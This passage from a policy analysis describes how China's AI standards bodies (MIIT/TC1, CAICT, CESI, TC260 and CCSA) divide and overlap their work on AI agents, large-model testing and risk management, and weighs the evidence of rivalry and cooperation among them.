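The committee has 41 members. According to TechNode, they include senior staff from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, along with experts from the chip designer Moore Threads, the robot maker Unitree and the carmaker Changan. Hundreds of other organizations have joined, presumably to take part in the working groups. The chair, Zheng Zhiming, is a mathematician and a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

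By the end of 2025 MIIT/TC1 had more than 800 member organizations and eight working groups. SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025* gives its output by stage:

- 88 standards had passed review in a working group.
- 52 were waiting for the ministry's approval.
- 18 were still under research.
- 22 were waiting for final approval.

SESEC does not explain whether these groups overlap, so the numbers cannot simply be added. They do show how much the committee had started in one year. By April 2026 the committee had more than 1,000 member organizations, according to SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization*. MIIT had issued 23 of its standards. Another 261 were at the proposal stage or in early research, and many of those may never become standards.

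The new subjects include what counts as part of the AI industry and how to classify AI companies, and MIIT/TC1 has obtained approval for standards on both. Officials could use these standards to decide which firms to include in industry statistics or which qualify for support, although SESEC does not report any such use yet.

### CAICT and the communications association

CAICT hosts and funds the secretariat of MIIT/TC1. This is a much larger role than it had in 2021, when it was one of several dozen contributors to CESI's white paper.

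MIIT/TC1 also gets drafts from the China Communications Standards Association (CCSA), an industry body. CCSA formed an AI committee, TC602, in March 2018, almost seven years before MIIT/TC1 was set up. TC602 does early research on possible standards. If a draft is good enough, it can go to MIIT/TC1 and become a sector standard, or CCSA can publish it as an association standard.

The people overlap too. CCSA's chairman, Wen Ku, is an adviser to MIIT/TC1, and CCSA's TC602 and MIIT/TC1 held their meetings in the same week in July 2025. According to SESEC's *CCSA/TC602 and MIIT/TC1 Deepen Collaboration for AI Standards and its Applications*, Wen said the two committees coordinate their preliminary reviews and have a clear division of duties. A company that wants to influence a sector standard therefore has a reason to join TC602, where some of the drafts start. CCSA's existing network also helps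 explain how a new committee had so many projects so soon.

### CESI and CAICT compared

Both institutes combine standards work with testing, but their committees and international links are different.

| | CESI | CAICT |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariats | TC260 and the AI subcommittee | MIIT/TC1 |
| Main kind of standard | National | Sector |
| International route in AI | ISO and IEC | International Telecommunication Union (ITU) |
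| Example of testing work | A platform for checking whether AI hardware and software work together | A benchmark for embodied AI |

CESI works on sector standards as well as national ones, and the institutes' sector projects can be closely related. Two of these projects cover embodied AI. Project 2024-1326T-SJ sets out how to collect data, and the AI subcommittee discusses it in its embodied AI working group. Project 2024-1328T-YD, which belongs to MIIT/TC1, describes benchmark tests. The project numbers are only two apart, which suggests that MIIT registered both in the same round of planning.

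The letters at the end follow an older division between electronics (SJ), CESI's traditional field, and communications (YD), CAICT's. A robot that learns from data and acts on its own does not clearly belong to either industry, so the code indicates the institute behind the project more than the type of technology.

The institutes also use their projects differently. According to SESEC, the AI subcommittee made a sector standard on data collection one of five parts of a system for evaluating embodied AI. The standard fills a gap among four national projects or proposals, which cover trustworthiness tests, data quality, large models for robots, and a six-level scale of intelligence.

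CAICT built a testing service on its project before MIIT published the standard. In the first round, six companies completed tests covering nine real-world scenarios and seven types of robot (SESEC's English text has "ontology types", apparently a literal translation of the Chinese word for a robot's body). SESEC reports that the project has also become the basis for an international standard at the ITU. CAICT can thus offer companies test results and a route to international standards work without waiting for a national standard.

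A drawback of this speed is that an institute that helps draft a test method and then runs the tests has an interest in methods that bring it more work. CESI is in a similar position, since it maintains the test platform in the table and the AI subcommittee plans a test bed to check whether products meet the subcommittee's hardware and software standards.

MIIT can develop a subject as a sector standard through CAICT or support a national document through CESI. It took the national route for the GB/Z 185-2026 series, which sets out how AI agents identify, find and communicate with one another. Ma Aiping reports in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* that CESI led the drafting, with Huawei, Tsinghua University and others. SAMR and SAC approved the series, but an MIIT official, Fan Bin, presented its progress to the press in June 2026. Fan told the Beijing News that more than 50 companies were already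 trying it out, and that MIIT would also push for standards on privacy, risk control and ethics.

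## Where the remits overlap

TC260, MIIT, CAICT and the AI subcommittee all work on AI agents. More than one body also works on large-model testing and AI risk management. In all three areas, several documents can apply to a single product, and they differ in how binding they are and usually in purpose.

### AI agents

Suppose a user asks a phone assistant to book a train ticket, pay for it and add the trip to a calendar. The assistant has to find the railway's booking agent, open other apps, pass on personal data and spend money. Four documents deal with these steps, but only one is finished.

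| What the assistant does | Document | Writer | Force and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the booking agent, checks its identity and calls its tools | GB/Z 185-2026, agent interconnection | The AI subcommittee | Guidance, released in June 2026 |
| Opens the calendar and payment apps | Project 20263106-Z-469, permissions in AI operating systems | TC28's operating systems group | Guidance, in development in June 2026 |
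| Sends and remembers the user's data | Data processing security requirements for AI agents | TC260's data security group, WG8 | Proposed national standard in spring 2026 |
| All of these, plus payment | Project 20263116-Q-252, basic security requirements for agent applications | TC260, on behalf of CAC | Mandatory, due by the end of 2027 |

**Interconnection.** The project list in SESEC's December 2025 report divides GB/Z 185 into seven parts: architecture, identity codes, identity management, agent descriptions, discovery, interaction and tool use. (Ma counts eight documents but names the same seven subjects.) The assistant would find the railway's agent through its description, check its identity and send a request in the agreed form. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) reports that SAMR wants one identity system for all agents, and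 that standard components should make agents cheaper to develop.

The operating systems group is working on how a phone grants an agent permissions and manages them throughout their lifecycle. Its members include Huawei and Xiaomi, which make both phones and the software on them. At the June 2026 meeting, according to SESEC, members also discussed permissions that change with the situation, as well as security when an agent works across several apps.

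TC260's proposal would require checks when an agent retrieves data, calls a tool or writes to its long-term memory. The railway's agent would receive only the details it needs for the ticket, not the whole conversation. Summaries and other derived data would get the same protection as the original. SESEC explains that two people would have to verify the operation for some high-impact uses, such as those in critical infrastructure.

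The CAC's mandatory security standard covers identity, permissions, tool use and data, so it overlaps with each of the other three documents. It adds logs, monitoring, emergency shutdown and human intervention in high-risk operations, and it places duties on manufacturers, developers and operators. *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (People's Posts and Telecommunications News, 2026) describes it as a standard for public-facing agents that will give regulators a basis for supervision, market access and testing.

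These documents mostly complement one another. The two guidance documents help engineers build agents that work together, while the mandatory standard sets minimum security requirements. They could still conflict once the unfinished texts are final. For instance, if the permissions guidance let an assistant keep its access to a payment app and the mandatory standard required fresh consent each time, the phone maker would have to follow the mandatory standard. CESI helps draft both GB/Z 185 and the mandatory standard, which should make such a conflict less likely.

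TC260 also duplicates some of its own work. SESEC's *Agenda of SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) shows that WG9 discussed a separate "basic specification for agent security" alongside the draft mandatory standard. MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026) lists identity checks, registration, discovery and tool use among the subjects of TC260's draft practice guide on interaction between agents. GB/Z 185 covers similar subjects, but TC260's draft focuses on their security, with measures against false identities, unauthorized access and errors that spread between agents.

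### Agent work at MIIT and CAICT

MIIT is also planning sector standards on agents. DoNews's *AI智能体标准立项，安全治理从模型走向接口协议* (2026) reports that MIIT sought comment on a batch of projects, including ones on AI safety governance, the classification of agent interfaces, and security for applications that use the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to outside tools. DoNews does not name the committee responsible, but MIIT/TC1 is the most likely one.

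SAMR's rules on sector standards might not stop these projects. The rule against duplication protects recommended national standards, and GB/Z 185 is a guidance document. The ban on cross-industry subjects is a more serious obstacle, because an agent connects to a tool in much the same way in a bank as in a factory.

CAICT has also helped produce two voluntary documents outside the standards system. The first, a guide from an industry alliance (AIIA, 2026), lists CAICT first among its authors. It covers the safe deployment of OpenClaw and similar agents. OpenClaw is an open-source agent framework that can run commands and open files on a user's computer. The second is a self-discipline convention on agents, which CAICT and 19 other organizations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched in November 2026.

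The convention calls for technology and standards for registering, describing and discovering agents, which are also subjects of GB/Z 185. In Cui Shuang's *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (Science and Technology Daily, 2026), CAICT vice president Ao Li says that connections between agents on different platforms are still in technical trials. Ao wants organizations with public credibility to provide shared services such as identity management. CAICT would be an obvious candidate, although Ao does not name any organization.

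### Is a mandatory agent standard premature?

SESEC reports three objections to the mandatory standard: the definition of "agent" is unclear, the technology is immature, and early rules could hold back innovation.

The definition of an agent is clearer than it was. In May 2026 CAC, NDRC and MIIT defined an agent as an intelligent system that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously. Zhao Jingwu (2026) quotes this definition in *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务*. TC260 had already defined an agent, in version 2.0 of its framework, as a system that perceives its environment, makes decisions and acts to reach specific goals. It added that agents generally have memory, can plan and can use tools.

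The two definitions do not quite match. An assistant that forgets everything after each request could be an agent under TC260's definition but would not meet a literal reading of the May definition. The mandatory standard's planned scope covers agents that can call system or local tools, which clearly includes the phone assistant in the example. It is less clear whether a chatbot that can only set an alarm should have to meet the same requirements.

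The objection that it is too early to set a standard is harder to answer. Zhao, who supports stronger security for agents, accepts that their technology, business models and division of labor are not yet settled. A detailed standard could therefore lock in today's designs. But waiting is also risky. Zhao points out that agents can search for weaknesses and write phishing messages without tiring, while defenders still rely on people.

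SAC approved the project despite the objections, so the argument is now about what the standard should contain. WG9 was still discussing the drafting on 18 July 2026, according to 每日新闻摘录. Zhao reports that China's new informatization plan also calls for better assessment and filing of agents. CAC could base the assessments on the mandatory standard, but it may want a filing system before the standard is ready.

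### Testing large models

The AI subcommittee's GB/T 45288 series has three published parts, on general requirements, test methods and the maturity of services built on large models. All three are recommended standards. Siemens was the only foreign company involved in developing the first two. (SESEC dates their publication to 29 December 2025, but their number is lower than that of a standard published in October, so they are probably older.)

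The subcommittee is extending the series to particular kinds of model. The parts on computer vision and multimodal models will be recommended standards, while those on code and speech will be guidance.

TC260's equivalent is GB/T 45654-2025, a recommended standard on basic security requirements for generative AI services. It covers services offered to the public, so a bank that runs a model only for its staff could test it under GB/T 45288 without coming under GB/T 45654. The provider of a public chatbot has reason to use both.

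The two remits overlap on safety. CESI presents the GB/T 45288 series as a way to check that a model's performance, safety and services comply with the law. Both the series and TC260's requirements support the 2023 measures on generative AI.

A draft practice guide from TC260's secretariat, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), combines standards from TC260 and the AI subcommittee. It refers developers to TC260's GB/T 45654 for tests of harmful, misleading, inaccurate or manipulated output, and takes its definition of a large model from the subcommittee's GB/T 45288.1. TC260's 2019 white paper recommended much the same approach.

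CAICT's tests have no legal force of their own, but companies can use the results to show customers how their products perform. Large-model evaluation is one of the 11 areas in MIIT/TC1's standards guidelines, according to SESEC. A sector standard on the subject would give CAICT's methods official backing.

CAICT's work covers security as well as performance. The program of a 2026 ITU workshop on agent security lists Wei Kai, director of CAICT's AI institute and secretary-general of MIIT/TC1, as moderator of the evaluation session. A colleague from the institute spoke on testing whether models and agents flatter their users, and MIIT gave opening remarks. CAICT can therefore develop security tests through the ITU while TC260 works through ISO and IEC.

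There may soon be another safety test for AI models. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that Chinese authorities have started to build a benchmark covering problems such as data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). MIIT appears to be involved. TC260's standard already covers the accuracy of output, so a company could get two different results for the same weakness.

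### Risk management

The AI subcommittee and TC260 have come closer to duplicating each other's work on risk management. The AI subcommittee's GB/T 46347-2025, from October 2025, scores an organization on six activities: planning, communication, assessment, treatment, monitoring and review. The total score determines the organization's level, from initial to optimization.

The standard is voluntary, but CESI has announced pilot assessments in the software, internet, finance and defence industries. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) expects large Chinese companies to start asking partners for such assessments. The standard covers risks including discrimination, privacy violations and deepfakes, and draws partly on TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework.

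TC260 is developing its own method for assessing the maturity of an organization's AI security. Under the January 2026 draft guide, each organization that builds or runs an AI application would need a maturity level at least as high as the application's risk grade. TC260 has five such grades, from low to especially major. An organization that fell short would have to improve or be replaced by another.

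GB/T 46347 measures how well an organization manages AI risk in general, while TC260's method would help decide whether the organization is ready for a particular application. Both would probably use much of the same evidence, including risk assessments, monitoring records and plans for dealing with problems. TC260's draft guide does not cite GB/T 46347, even though the AI subcommittee drew on TC260's framework when writing that standard. A company could therefore have to prepare two sets of paperwork, with no assurance that a good result in one assessment would count towards the other.

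TC260 is moving ahead with its system. China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) reports that the draft standard on risk grades was released in July. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes appendices on grading principles and on managing the risks of agents.

In December 2025 the AI subcommittee discussed a proposed national standard on managing the risks of generative AI. The proposal's main drafters, from Alibaba Cloud, also contribute to ISO/IEC TS 25568, the Chinese-led international guidance on the same subject. They planned to borrow the guidance's structure but change the technical content so much that the national standard would not count as an adoption of it.

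Many Chinese experts wanted to publish the national standard before the international one was finished, hoping to establish an early regulatory framework for generative AI in China. TC260's security requirements already serve that purpose. Xinhua reported that in November 2026 SAMR described the international guidance as a response to deepfakes and model "poisoning", in which attackers corrupt a model, for instance through its training data. TC260 also tells developers, in its draft guide, to check their training data for poisoning.

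A national standard based on the international guidance could still be useful if it gave companies a general process and referred them to TC260 for security requirements. If it instead set its own limits on harmful output, companies would have two recommended standards for the same problem, and neither would automatically override the other.

**Particular industries.** The six WG9 drafts that were close to public comment in July 2026 give guidance for broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government services. None covers manufacturing or telecommunications, MIIT's main fields. This could be a deliberate division of labor, but TC260 does work in those fields, and in the spring its secretariat released technical reports on industrial robots with AI, 6G networks and satellite communications.

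### Evidence of rivalry

The documented disputes in these committees are about what standards should contain, not which committee should write them. Participants disagreed about the mandatory agent standard, and experts reacted very badly to a draft from the AI subcommittee on a common programming model for AI chips, because many major chips could not meet its requirements.

The case for rivalry between committees therefore rests mostly on inference. In its account of MIIT/TC1's December 2025 meeting, SESEC suggests that MIIT/TC1 and the AI subcommittee might compete, but it gives no example. MIIT's chief engineer had just urged MIIT/TC1 to become a leading standards organization with international influence, while the AI subcommittee already had a large program and an established role in ISO and IEC.

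Four months later, SESEC made a similar point about AI chips. It thinks the AI subcommittee prefers quick guidance documents partly to get ahead of other committees. This is plausible, although fast-changing chip technology is also a reason.

Similar projects in different committees are not necessarily a sign that the committees are competing for control. Proposals can overlap even within one working group. At TC260's spring meeting, WG8 had two proposals with the same title, on labeling network data, from two different applicants.

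Money is a stronger reason to expect competition, since CESI and CAICT both stand to gain from test methods that bring them business. This does not show that either has tried to block the other's work.

### Evidence of cooperation

Officials' statements clarify the overlap less than they seem to. SESEC reported that Wen Ku described a clear division of duties, but he was referring to MIIT/TC1 and the communications association's AI committee, not to TC260 or the AI subcommittee.

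In practice, organisations working on AI standards cooperate across remits. In April 2026, CAICT experts attended a CESI meeting on international AI standards, where CAICT reported on the ITU and Huawei reported on ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. In June, CAICT experts joined CESI and several manufacturers to review TC28's standards on smart devices. China Mobile leads the drafting of the mandatory agent standard and built on earlier research in TC260, MIIT/TC1, the communications association and the ITU.

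The lists of drafters and sponsors are more mixed:

| Document | Named first | Others named |
|---|---|---|
| GB/Z 185-2026 | CESI | Huawei, Tsinghua University, Inspur |
| Mandatory agent standard | China Mobile | CESI, the national computer emergency response centre |
| TC260's draft guide on AI applications | CESI | 21 others, including Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Ant and Xiaomi |
| Convention on agents | CAICT | Huawei, Tencent, Ant, Alibaba, Douyin |
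| AIIA's guide to OpenClaw | CAICT | Tencent Cloud |

Huawei appears in three rows, and Alibaba and Ant each appear in two. These companies can carry ideas from one group to another, and they have good reason to oppose conflicting requirements.

CESI and CAICT never appear in the same row. This may be partly chance, because most of the lists are incomplete. For example, more than 30 organizations worked on GB/Z 185, and TC260's list ends with "and others". The list includes at least two MIIT institutes besides CESI, so CAICT's absence does not mean that MIIT was left out. Any rivalry is more likely to be between CESI and CAICT, which both belong to MIIT, than between MIIT and CAC.
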